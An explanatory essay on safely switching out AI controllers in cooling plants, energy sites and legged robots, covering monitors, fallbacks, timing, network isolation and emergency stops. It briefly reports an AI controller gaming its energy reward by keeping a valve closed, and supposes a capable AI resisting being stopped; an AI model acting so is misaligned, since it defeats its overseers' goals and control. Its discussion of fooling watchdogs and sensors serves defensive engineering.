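- The fallback controller is simpler and less efficient, but engineers understand it well enough to trust it.
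- The monitor switches from the first to the second while the fallback can still bring the plant back to safety.

The monitor therefore needs a stricter test than whether the plant is within its limits. Suppose a server hall must stay below 27 °C. It is at 26 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute, and the fallback takes three minutes to stop the rise. The hall is still within its limit, but it will reach 27.5 °C even if the monitor switches to the fallback immediately. The monitor should have switched before the hall reached 25.5 °C.

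There is some evidence that correcting an AI controller from outside works better than relying on its training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that learned by imitation and then had its unsafe actions corrected. It broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that learned safety only through penalties in their reward. Ali and colleagues also found that an AI rewarded for using less energy than the target could earn that reward by keeping a valve closed while the room became uncomfortable.

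A watchdog is a simple monitor, a timer that the controller has to reset at regular intervals. If the controller crashes or its connection fails, the timer runs out and the fallback takes over. A cloud-based controller particularly needs a watchdog, because without one, a lost connection could leave the plant on its last settings while the servers get busier. The fallback must also run without the cloud, since staff may cut the network links during an attack. However, a watchdog detects only missed resets, so malware can avoid triggering it by continuing to reset the timer while sending harmful settings.

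A system therefore needs to watch for suspicious commands as well. The University of Illinois paper *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone that can keep flying safely after a cyberattack disables its flight controller. The drone also returns home if it detects a suspicious change to its flight plan.

In the hotel system, only one program can send commands to the building management system, and the AI can only advise that program. Fixed rules limit each valve to a change of 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, so closing a fully open valve takes ten cycles, or roughly 50 minutes. This gives staff and software much more time to notice a mistake. The fallback should not have the same limit in an emergency, because reopening the valve would take just as long.

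Ali and colleagues also set a rule that removes the AI from control if its measured violation rate reaches 60 per cent. That threshold may be tolerable in a hotel, where the consequence is a stuffy room, but a server hall would need a much stricter one. Each hotel also runs the AI and its safety rules on one small computer, alongside other services and unrelated software. An intruder who took over that computer could probably change both the AI and its limits. Like the safety controllers targeted in the Triton attack, the monitor and fallback need their own hardware and accounts to survive an intrusion.

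Engineers usually design the fallback for a plant whose equipment works, but in a combined incident some of it may have failed. If a pump has failed, a recovery that normally takes three minutes might take ten or be impossible. The hall could then overheat even if the monitor switches to the fallback in time. The recovery time in the safety calculation should therefore assume a serious equipment fault.

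### How quickly the switch must happen

The plant stays safe if

detection time + switching time + recovery time < safety margin ÷ rate of drift.

The safety margin is how far the normal condition is from the limit, and the rate of drift is how fast the plant moves towards the limit in the worst case. Suppose the server hall normally runs at 23 °C and its limit is 27 °C, a margin of 4 °C. At a drift of 0.5 °C a minute, it would reach the limit in 8 minutes.

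| | Check every 5 minutes | Check every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, at worst | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Switching | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Recovery | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Temperature rise in that time | 5 °C | 3 °C |
| Result | 1 °C above the limit | 1 °C below the limit |

These numbers are illustrative. Google's controller also worked in five-minute cycles, but Gamble and Gao describe its safety monitoring as continuous, so the first column is not an estimate of how Google's system would perform.

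The second column applies only if the monitor detects the fault at its first check. This is plausible if it checks the AI's commands and can detect, for example, that the AI has halved the water flow. If it checks only the hall temperature, it also has to wait for the temperature to reach an alarm level. With an alarm at 24 °C, that takes two minutes, and the next check may be another minute away. Detection then takes 3 minutes and the total is 8, which leaves no margin. An alarm at 23.5 °C reduces the total to 7 minutes, but waiting for a second reading to confirm the first brings it back to 8. An alarm this close to the normal temperature will also cause more false switches.

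Recovery time is easy to underestimate. When Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers, they discarded two hours of data after every handover so that the effects of one would not distort the results of the other. This was a statistical precaution and does not mean that the plant was unsafe for two hours, but it does suggest that a controller can still affect a plant long after it has been switched out.

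Liquid-cooled chips may leave much less time to switch out an AI controller. Phaidra advertises that its *Liquid Cooling Agent* reduces temperature spikes from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. If the temperature rose steadily by 5 °C in one minute, a 4 °C margin would last 48 seconds, too little time for a person to investigate and approve the switch.

According to the same product page, operators can safely use warmer water, which saves energy but uses up some of the margin. Suppose an operator keeps a margin of 4 °C because the AI holds spikes to 1 °C. If the monitor then rejects the AI, the conventional controller takes over and the next 5 °C spike exceeds the limit, however quickly the switch happened. The operator has to size the margin for the fallback, or reduce the servers' workload as part of the switch. I think leaving too little margin for the fallback is the easiest mistake to make with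 a successful AI controller, because the better the AI performs, the more tempting it is to reduce the margin.

An attack on several cooling units at once makes the calculation stricter, because all of them use up the same margin. Badr and Al Maruf (2025) prove a condition for this case in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*. Each unit's worst-case drift rate, multiplied by the time an attacker can control it, gives the amount of margin it can use up. If these amounts add up to no more than the full margin, the system stays safe whatever the order or overlap of the attacks. For example, one compromised unit might warm the hall by 0.5 °C a minute and another by 0.25 °C a minute, with each taking 6 minutes to recover. They would add 3 °C and 1.5 °C, so either alone would stay within a 4 °C margin, but together they would exceed it.

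Badr and Al Maruf tested their method in a simulation of three connected rooms whose average temperature had to stay between 15 and 20 °C. The rooms stayed within the limits with the recovery times they had calculated, using 4.85 of the 5 units of margin in the worst case, but not with longer recovery times. The simulated recoveries took fractions of a second, so the experiment is better evidence for the mathematics than for how a real building would behave. The proof requires enough time between waves of attacks for the system to regain its full margin.

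### False readings and independent sensors

All these calculations assume the monitor can detect the problem. Suppose an intruder freezes the reported hall temperature at 23 °C and then reduces the cooling. A monitor that relies on this reading never switches to the fallback, so checking every minute is no better than checking every hour. If an operator notices the heat and switches manually, the fallback may read the same 23 °C and keep the cooling low.

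The model's confidence score offers little protection against false sensor readings, because readings that resemble those of an ordinary day can produce a confident prediction. Badr and Al Maruf's proof covers attacks on the commands sent to equipment, but they leave attacks on sensors to future work.

Ali and colleagues limit the effect of bad data on their temperature-forecasting model, which learns continuously. Their software rejects impossible values and restricts how much the model can change in each five-minute cycle. This works well against a brief glitch, because the next genuine reading moves the model back. But an intruder who sends plausible false values all day can move the model 288 times, with no genuine readings to move it back.

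Comparing sensors can expose the deception. Luo and colleagues found faulty calibration by comparing the temperature of the water leaving a chiller with the temperature in the common pipe downstream, which should nearly match when only one chiller is running. The two sensors need separate communication paths, as in the dam example, or an intruder could make their readings match.

The comparison can also use different physical quantities. A hall whose servers draw 1 megawatt produces about 1 megawatt of heat. If 12 litres of water a second pass through the cooling system and warm by 10 °C, they remove only about 0.5 megawatts. The other half is heating the hall, so a steady reading of 23 °C cannot be right for long. The calculation does not identify which reading is false, but in a server hall the first response can be to increase the cooling, whichever reading is false.

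An independent thermometer that the monitor reads every minute restores the 6-minute total in the table. The fallback also needs a trustworthy reading, or a way to work without one. For example, a thermostat wired directly to the water valve could open it fully at 25 °C. If the hall warmed by 0.5 °C a minute, it would then have 4 minutes before reaching its limit, enough for a 3-minute recovery. An intruder who tampered with the thermostat could still force full cooling, but this would mostly waste energy. The choice is harder in plants where an unnecessary switch is dangerous.

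### The December 2025 guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian and allied agencies, recommends much of this approach. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because they can produce plausible but false information. They want operators to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control and to set thresholds for switching, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. Safety procedures and incident response plans should cover the ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

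The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI system persistent access to it. A read-only advisory system such as Prism fits this preference more easily than Google's 2018 design, in which the cloud sent settings to the data centre every five minutes.

The guidance creates no legal duties, and CISA and ASD's ACSC state that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". The guidance also sets no maximum time for detection or switching. The server hall in the first column of the table could have a threshold, a conventional fallback and a written procedure for bypassing the AI, and still overheat if detection or switching took too long.

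The agencies note that timing requirements vary significantly by sector, which is a good reason not to set one time limit for everybody. A limit that suits a server hall could be far too slow for a turbine. But the agencies could ask each operator to calculate the time available and show that the switch is fast enough. For robots and vehicles, Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes after testers deliberately introduce a fault.

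The advice to keep a human in the loop also needs a time limit. In the second column of the table, a person would have less than two minutes to understand the alarm and approve the switch. HSE assumes that operators in well-designed systems fail one time in ten, so it is safer to let the monitor make the switch automatically and have a person review the decision afterwards.

The agencies mention alternative sensors as a way to check the AI, but they do not require the monitor or the fallback to have its own sensors. They also leave it unclear whether a language model is making a safety decision when it only advises an operator who has a minute to act and no time to check the advice.

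The guidance gives no test for returning control to the AI. In the hotel system, the AI can take control after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted violation rate is below 40 per cent, or when an operator approves it. This performance test may be reasonable after an ordinary fault, but a model compromised in an attack could pass it and then cause harm once it regains control. After an attack, staff also need to restore the model from a trusted copy and confirm that the intruder can no longer change it.

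## The attack on Polish energy sites, December 2025: running without the control network

A fallback controller has to work without the network, whether staff or attackers have cut it. On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled the equipment linking at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms to regional grid operators, but the farms kept generating power. The same day, intruders stopped the controllers at a small heat plant, and staff had to restart the equipment while the intruders were still in the network. The incident involved no AI controller, but one would have depended on the same links.

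### Thirty farms out of sight

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation, usually with nobody on site. A remote terminal unit (RTU) at the substation sends readings to the regional grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which Poland's national incident response team published in January 2026, describes how the attackers disabled these units. At most of the farms they installed corrupted firmware that made the RTUs restart endlessly, and at others they deleted the RTUs' files. They also cut off access to the converters that connect serial equipment to the network, and wiped some of the on-site computers that display the substation's condition.

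The farms' firewalls accepted logins from the internet without a second login step, and many devices behind them still had factory passwords. Some RTUs could have checked the manufacturer's signature on new firmware, but nobody had switched this feature on. The American alert *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* adds that response plans should allow for control devices that no longer work at all. Spare RTUs and offline copies of their settings would be a sensible start.

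The grid operators could no longer see readings from the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and the national transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the power system. According to CERT Polska, even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the system at the time. But the attackers' access might also have let them disrupt generation, so it may have continued partly because they chose other targets.

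A farm may also have been unsafe even though it kept generating. In two cases, the attackers disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the faulty equipment. If a disabled relay has no backup, stopping generation may be safer than continuing, because the next short circuit could destroy a transformer.

If an AI model in the grid operator's control room had been managing these farms, it would have lost their power and voltage readings, its ability to limit their output, and any confirmation that its commands had worked. Suppose each farm was producing 20 megawatts, for a total of 600. Software that recorded missing readings as zero would lead the model to order 600 megawatts of unneeded replacement power. Software that kept the last readings would be right at first, but if the farms' output then fell by a third, the model's figure would be 200 megawatts too high.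 The software should instead mark the readings as unknown and show how old the last good ones are, so that the model or its fallback can allow for the uncertainty.

An AI controller at the farm that used local sensors and did not need a cloud service could have kept working if the attackers had not reached it. The only sign of AI in the incident was in the malware. CERT Polska believes a language model probably wrote part of a file-wiping script the attackers used against a manufacturing company on the same day.

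### The two heat plants

The attackers also targeted a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. They tried to wipe its computers, but security software detected changes to decoy files and halted the malware on more than 100 machines. CERT Polska describes no interruption to the heat supply.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down at about 7 a.m. Staff said that the intruders had put the controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

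Plant staff assumed that the contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake, so they reported the stoppage for information only. This was a reasonable guess, like the hardware diagnosis after the first Triton shutdown. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Staff who knew only about their own plant would have had much less reason to suspect an attack.

Recovery began at about 7:30, but the intruders stayed active in the network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours they might have been able to stop the restored controllers again. The factory resets erased the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. It would have been better to disconnect the plant first and, if the process allowed, copy the logs before resetting anything, though the operators had good reason to hurry because a town depended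 on the plant for heat in winter.

The attackers got in through a private mobile-data network that the regional grid operator managed for communication with energy sites. A router at a wind farm they had already compromised was on this network, as was a controller with a built-in modem at the heat plant. Because of a misconfiguration, any device on the network could contact any other. The grid operator had required its own readings and commands to use a serial link, which made an attack on its control room harder, but it had set no rules for the router's administration port. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work this out.

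### Choosing the boundary

Staff can cut only the links they know about. An inventory of the heat plant's connections would have missed the intruders' route if it covered the office network and the main firewall but not the modem. In isolation guidance written with international partners, ASD's ACSC (2026) tells operators to record every connection to the systems they most need, including vendor access, cloud services, other utilities, and any mobile, radio or satellite link. It advises treating every link that a telecoms carrier provides as potentially hostile.

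The boundary should enclose everything that has to work together while the site is isolated. At a heat plant, that means the boilers, pumps, sensors, local controllers and the screens operators use to run them. Office computers, equipment vendors and a cloud-hosted AI model are outside it. The safety system should have its own boundary inside this one, as the Triton case showed.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2026, describes three isolation strategies. A site can cut every external link, cut only the affected service, or cut all links except those whose hardware enforces the direction of data flow. A site where every device can reach every other has little choice but to cut every external link. A site with a well-separated network may be able to disconnect one compromised vendor and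 keep the others connected.

Next, staff have to find out what will stop working. Many of the dependencies are in supporting services that nobody thinks of as part of the process:

- **Time.** A clock that drifts by four seconds a day is six minutes wrong after three months. Windows domain logins fail by default when clocks differ by more than five minutes, and logs from different machines become hard to compare. A local time source avoids this.
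- **Identity.** If the server that checks passwords is in the office network, operators may be unable to log in to their own screens.
- **Vendor services.** Engineering software may need to contact a licence server. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), American guidance that assumes an intruder is already inside the network, recommends keeping licensed copies on site.
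- **The AI model.** A cloud model's set points stop arriving. A local model may keep running but lose the weather forecasts or electricity prices it uses, so its choices can become worse without any visible fault.
- **Building services.** Somebody must be able to control the backup power and the cooling for the control computers from inside the boundary.

ASD's ACSC recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a partial test can miss dependencies. Suppose the boiler controls get the time from a server in the turbine controls, and that server gets it from the office. If staff disconnect only the boiler controls from the office, everything still works. If they disconnect the turbine controls as well, both systems lose their time source.

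### What each actuator does when the signal stops

A fail-safe valve moves to its safe position when it loses its own signal. Cutting the plant's outside links doesn't trigger this, because the local controller still has power and the valve still has its signal. Unless somebody has programmed the controller to do otherwise, it may continue with the last set point it received.

The designer therefore has to make two decisions for each piece of equipment. In a heat plant and a wind farm, they might look like this:

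| Equipment | If its own signal or power fails | If only outside commands stop |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler fuel valve | Closes, so that unburnt fuel cannot collect | Local controller keeps the water at a preset temperature |
| Cooling-water valve | Opens | Local controller follows its own thermometer |
| Large valve in a district-heating main | Holds its position, because closing suddenly could burst the pipe | Holds until staff move it by hand |
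| Heating-network pump | Stops, and a standby pump on another supply starts | Runs at a fixed speed |
| Wind turbine | Brakes and disconnects from the grid | Keeps the last output limit for ten minutes, then uses a preset limit |

The columns must differ. For example, if the fuel valve closed whenever the network failed, an attacker could leave a town without heat just by breaking a link.

Holding valves in their last position avoids sudden changes, but it is safe only for a limited time. Suppose an AI model has set the flow into a tank at 46 litres a minute and the flow out at 40, and is due to rebalance them shortly. If staff cut the link and both valves hold, the tank gains 6 litres a minute. With 300 litres of free space, it overflows after 50 minutes. The local controller needs a timer that switches the valves to preset, balanced flows well before then, or a level sensor that closes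 the inlet.

In an attack, the last command may have come from the intruder. Cutting the link stops further commands but leaves the last one in force, even if it is harmful. After an attack, the controller should switch to settings that engineers chose beforehand and stored where no one can change them over the network.

### Cutting, checking and running by hand

The guidance from ASD's ACSC includes a graduated plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The company first disables remote workers' access to the control systems, then remote access from its own offices. Next, it cuts all links between operational and other networks, followed by the less important links between operational networks. Finally, it isolates the vital systems completely. The company defines the trigger for each step in advance.

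With an AI controller, there is a good case for adding a step at the start. Staff would switch to the fallback controller while the outside links still worked, check that the process was steady, and then cut the model's ability to send commands. If the fallback malfunctioned, they could still consult remote experts. This order suits a rising threat, but if an intruder is already moving valves, staff should cut every inbound route at once, provided that the equipment moves to a safe position when it loses its signal.

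Staff may need to cut the connection physically. At the Polish farms, the attackers had administrator rights on the firewalls, so they could have reversed any blocking rule that staff added. Unplugging the cable or switching off the modem works even if the firewall is compromised. NCSC accepts isolation by changing network rules only if the device that enforces them is secure and up to date.

Staff then have to confirm locally that the isolation works and that the process is safe. They can test the isolation by trying to reach the control network from outside and looking for unexpected routes. ASD's ACSC recommends repeating such checks throughout the isolation, since somebody may reconnect a cable by mistake. To check the process, someone should read a gauge at the boiler or look at the valve, because an intruder may have altered the operators' screens before the isolation.

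*CI Fortify* (2025), from ASD's ACSC, asks Australian operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA started an American version in May 2026 that aims for "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network. It also wants them to practise manual operation in case isolation fails.

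Manual operation requires many staff. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays and sickness are included. Thirty normally unstaffed substations would need about 150 people. These sites have to remain safe with nobody present, and operators may have to keep some communication with them. ASD's ACSC acknowledges that full physical isolation may be impossible for widely spread systems and recommends strong encryption over the remaining links, using separate encryption devices.

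Before reconnecting, staff should compare the controllers' programs with trusted backups, change the passwords and close the route the intruder used. CISA suggests comparing file hashes (short values that change if a file changes) or using engineering software to compare a backup with the running code. Staff should then restore one link at a time and watch its traffic, starting with links that only carry data out.

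The Polish investigation took more than three months, longer than the Australian planning target. A plant facing an investigation that long may have to reconnect some links before it knows how the intruders got in. The cautious compromise is to restore only the links whose purpose and traffic staff can fully explain. At the small heat plant, the modem would have been a good candidate to leave disconnected, because it connected the plant to devices the plant did not control.

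### Sending data out without letting commands in

Remote staff often need only to see what a plant is doing, but a standing inbound connection also lets a vendor log in at any hour to diagnose a fault and change a setting. Anyone who steals the vendor's account gets the same access.

One alternative is a data diode, a hardware gateway that passes data in only one direction. In a common design, a light source on the plant side sends data down an optical fibre to a receiver on the other side, with no return path. NCSC recommends using a one-way transfer to copy the plant's historian, the database of its past readings, to a separate network segment, where office systems and outside experts can query the copy. An intruder who takes over the copy cannot reach the plant through the diode.

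A diode is also useful during isolation, because staff may be able to leave it connected when they cut everything else. The grid operator could still see a wind farm's output, for example, but not change it. A diode alone would not have preserved the Polish operators' view, because the attackers destroyed the RTUs that produced the data. The diode and the equipment feeding it would have needed to be out of the attackers' reach.

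An outbound connection can still carry commands into a plant. NCSC advises that all connections should start from inside the control network, so that the plant need not leave a port open to the outside. This makes the connection harder for outsiders to find than an open port. But once the plant has contacted a cloud-based AI model, the model can send set points back in its replies, and so can an attacker who controls the model. Installing a second diode for the return traffic doesn't solve this, and NCSC specifically warns against pairing diodes in this way and relying on software to make the incoming data safe.

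With a true one-way link, a cloud model can only advise. An operator that wants the model to control the plant directly can run the model inside the boundary and send only readings out. Updates are then slower, because somebody has to bring in each new version and check it. ASD's ACSC notes that isolated sites rely more on USB drives and similar media, and that the computers that scan them may lack recent updates. It also warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations by blocking the replies that some protocols require.

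### Refrigerators in France and battery plants worldwide

A later attack, on the night of 11 October 2026, reached the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets. Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026) gives early counts of at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and nearly 100 Coopérative U shops. ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026) gives a later total of 700 in its headline.

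Refrigerators normally warm up briefly to remove frost. According to Xinhua, the attackers forced this defrosting to run continuously with a target of 50 °C, and shops had to destroy fresh and frozen food. The equipment came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, and France's cybersecurity agency found a vulnerability in software the company supplied.

If the controllers stored the new settings, disconnecting them would not have cooled the food. The shops would also have needed to restore the old settings or switch to a local thermostat. A simple interlock outside the networked controller could have limited the damage, for example by cutting power to the defrost heater whenever the cabinet was above 8 °C. The attackers would then have had to spoil the food another way, such as by switching off the compressors.

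LG Energy Solution, a South Korean battery maker, cut its own network. It detected an attack early on Sunday 6 December 2026 and shut down its systems in Korea and abroad to stop the attack from spreading, according to *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* (Antoniuk, 2026). Production stopped at all 15 plants. Seven had restarted by Monday after security checks, and 13 by Tuesday morning, according to *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories* (Lee, 2026). The last two were awaiting safety inspections.

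According to media reports that Antoniuk cites, the company had so far found no evidence that the attackers gained control of its plants. If that holds, the precaution caused most of the lost production. It may still have been right, since the company could not have known on Sunday morning how far the attack would spread. But the Polish farms kept generating without their outside links, while LG's factories either could not run without theirs or were not allowed to.

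### How early to isolate

The more it costs to isolate a plant, the more evidence staff need before doing it. Suppose an attack would cause €2 million of damage and isolation would prevent it. If the plant can run by hand for an extra €20,000, isolating makes financial sense once the chance of an attack exceeds 1 per cent. If isolation halts production and costs €500,000, the chance has to exceed 25 per cent. Preparing a plant to run alone therefore lets staff act on weaker warnings, which is useful even if no attack ever succeeds. The calculation leaves out injuries, which would usually be a reason to act even earlier.

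Operators may have little time to gather evidence. Suppose an intruder can get from the office network to the control network in 15 minutes. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes, an analyst takes 10 minutes to check it, and finding a manager with the authority to isolate the plant takes another 5. The decision comes after 20 minutes, 5 minutes after the intruder could have reached the control network.

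The Polish heat plant had about 11 days to respond to the intruders, who first entered its network around 18 December, scanned it on the 21st and stopped the controllers on the 29th. Faster approval would not have helped, because nobody had noticed them. Staff need both an alarm for unusual traffic and a quick way to act on it.

A practical solution is to let software cut the links whose loss would do little harm. Within seconds, it could suspend a vendor's remote access or an AI model's permission to send commands, and the fallback controller would take over. If the alarm was false, the plant would run a little less efficiently for an hour. Full isolation can have physical consequences, so people should normally make that decision, under approval rules agreed beforehand. CISA recommends naming the staff authorised to disconnect systems and defining when they should do it. It also warns that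 aggressive isolation can itself disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents, but suggests that shutting the plant down may be better if the compromise has reached the safety network.

Early isolation also cuts staff off from outside help when they may need it most. The vendor's engineer can no longer inspect a faulty turbine remotely, and an outside security team can't follow the intruder's movements. At an unstaffed site, nobody may be watching. A one-way link can still show an expert live readings, and the expert can then give instructions by telephone to someone at the controls. This works only if the telephone doesn't use the network that staff have cut and the person at the controls knows how to carry out the instructions. ASD's ACSC recommends arranging emergency communications in advance, along with priority support contracts, because many operators may need the same few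 specialists at once.

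## Legged and humanoid robots: machines that fall when power is cut

Cutting the power is the simplest and most trusted way to stop a machine, but it can make a two-legged robot fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so it has no safe position to default to when it loses power, unlike a valve that can spring shut and stay shut.

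### Why an arm can lose power safely

A factory robot arm is bolted to the floor, and its joints usually have brakes that springs clamp shut when the power goes off, so a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, leaves the arm fixed in place. The brakes work without software or sensor readings, and the arm stays safe for as long as the power is off.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls machines that become safe when their power is cut fail-passive. The researchers, who work for Siemens, cite a company reference design in which two contactors cut the power. The contactors' estimated rate of dangerous failures is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or about one in 79,000 years. A walking robot has to replace the contactors with software that keeps it standing, and nobody has an equivalent figure for that software.

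Adding brakes to the legs would not solve the problem. A robot standing squarely on both feet might stay upright if its joints locked, but one in the middle of a step, with its weight already past the supporting foot, would topple.

### How long the fall takes

The simplest model of this fall treats the robot as a rigid pole with all its mass at height *h*, tipping about a point on the floor. Gravity turns the pole with a torque of about *mghθ*, where *θ* is the lean past the balance point in radians. The pole's resistance to turning is *mh²*. Dividing one by the other gives an angular acceleration of (*g*/*h*)*θ*, so the further the robot leans, the faster it tips. If it starts at rest with a lean of *θ₀*, the solution is

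*θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))*

The function cosh starts at 1, grows slowly and then roughly exponentially. With the centre of mass 1 metre up and an initial lean of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, the fall goes like this:

| Time after power is cut | Lean |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 3° |
| 0.5 seconds | 7° |
| 0.8 seconds | 18° |
| 1.0 second | 33° |
| 1.2 seconds | 61° |

After 1.2 seconds the centre of mass is moving at more than 3 metres a second, and it reaches the floor about 0.14 seconds later. The formula assumes small angles, but solving the full equation changes the time taken to reach 61 degrees by less than a hundredth of a second. Treating the robot as a rigid pole is a bigger simplification, because a real robot's knees may fold without power, which makes the direction of the fall harder to predict.

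Motion shortens the time further. If the centre of mass is already moving forward at 0.5 metres a second when power is cut, the same robot reaches 61 degrees in about 0.74 seconds. Halving the height of the centre of mass also shortens the original time, from 1.2 seconds to 0.85.

A person standing next to a falling robot has little time to notice and step away. A 50-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 1 metre up releases about 490 joules as it falls, roughly twice its kinetic energy when running at 3 metres a second.

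### Four-legged robots under attack

Four legs provide more support than two, but a trotting or climbing robot must still place each foot at the right moment to stay upright. Sabouri's survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds ordinary emergency stops inadequate for this reason. They are designed for machines that stay put when their motors stop, but a four-legged robot halfway up a staircase may have only two feet on the ground.

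The survey also describes how an attacker could exploit the stop without taking over the motors. False readings from a laser-based distance sensor might make a robot on stairs detect an obstacle that isn't there and stop abruptly. Sabouri estimates that the robot could fall less than half a second later.

Sabouri cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which uncontrolled falls produced impact speeds roughly three times those of a controlled descent, and therefore about nine times the energy, since energy grows with the square of speed. Zhang and colleagues also predicted falls with 95 per cent accuracy and 395 milliseconds of warning, which could give a robot time to start bending its legs.

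A controlled descent still needs working sensors and commands, and an attack may have corrupted both. Sabouri lists recovery under these conditions as an unsolved, high-priority problem. The robot has to choose a sequence of movements that suits its speed, the terrain and which feet are on the ground, often in less than a second. A crouch that is safe with four feet down may be impossible with one leg in the air. One control method kept a four-legged robot stable despite communication delays of up to 500 milliseconds, but its designers did not build it to handle malicious commands. Another can recover from compromised sensors, but its developers tested it on wheeled and flying vehicles.

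A force calculation can help detect false sensor readings. A 50-kilogram robot standing still must press on the floor with a total force of about 490 newtons. If its foot sensors add up to 300 newtons, either a reading is false or the robot is already dropping. The heat calculation for the server hall is a similar check, but the safe response there was more cooling, whereas the robot still has to work out which sensor to trust before it can choose where to put its foot.

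The evidence is uneven. Sabouri reviewed 130 publications but classed only 15 as peer-reviewed work validated on four-legged robots, and many of the attack timings are engineering estimates. The argument against cutting power in mid-stride follows from the mechanics, so it doesn't depend on those estimates.

### A stop that keeps the robot standing

Ding and colleagues built a stop of this kind for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that moved small cubes beside a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the cell's open side. When someone crossed its beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the cell sent a wireless command, and the robot came to a balanced standstill.

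Stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over. If the command arrives mid-step, the robot generally has to put its foot down before it can stand still. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1 second. Detection, computing and ordinary radio delay brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds.

That delay affects how close people can be. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, someone could cover 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, more than the shorter side of the cell. If the radio link also fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, which raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. Neither distance includes the robot's movement towards the person. Limiting the robot to slow walking on a restricted route would therefore be part of the protection.

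The category of this stop is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends by cutting the power. Keeping the robot standing with its motors on looks more like category 2, which ISO 13850 does not allow for an emergency stop.

A standing robot can still fall if its software crashes or its battery runs out. A controlled sit-down before power is removed would be safer. Lowering the centre of mass from 1 metre to 30 centimetres cuts the energy of a later fall by 70 per cent, and a robot sitting securely on the floor cannot fall any further. A switch that closes under the robot's weight could confirm that it is down before a contactor cuts the power.

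But an intruder might keep the power on by preventing the sit-down, so the designer has to decide what happens in that case. One option is a hardware timer that cuts the power after, say, five seconds, whatever the robot's posture. The robot may fall and be damaged, but if people have had time to leave the cell, that is better than leaving it under an intruder's control. In a crowded corridor, the fall could injure someone.

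### Keeping the balance controller out of reach

The software that keeps the robot upright needs better protection than the AI planner that chooses its next action. In a sound design, the balance controller has its own processor and accounts, and connects directly to the gyroscope and joint sensors. The planner can request a walking speed or a hand position, but it cannot change the balance software or block a stop. A sufficiently capable AI system may resist being stopped, so the stop path must not pass through the model.

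The balance controller must also limit the planner's commands. Sabouri describes filters that replace a dangerous command with the nearest safe one. If the planner commands 2 metres a second but the robot's posture allows only 0.8, the filter passes on 0.8. The filter protects against unsafe commands from the planner, but a false gyroscope reading can make it calculate the wrong limit. Feng and colleagues recommend checking whether an AI's proposed actions are physically feasible and adding hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands.

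The Siemens prototype does not yet have this separation. The software that receives the stop command runs on the robot's onboard computer alongside the balance software, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the computer is not safety-rated. Sabouri lists the G1 among the models affected by a Bluetooth flaw published in 2025. If an intruder gained full control of the onboard computer, the robot could lose its stop receiver and its balance at the same time.

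Runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a trusted fallback, is harder for legged robots than for a cooling plant because the fallback may itself be a trained neural network. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tries to establish when such a fallback works. The researchers simulated stops from many moments in a G1 humanoid's task and recorded whether the robot reached a stable posture without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a second network to predict the outcome, so that it could trigger a stop before the robot reached a position from which stopping would fail.

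Steady walking was relatively safe. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down objects, because the fallback moved its arms without accounting for nearby equipment. A stop can therefore cause a collision even if the robot keeps its balance.

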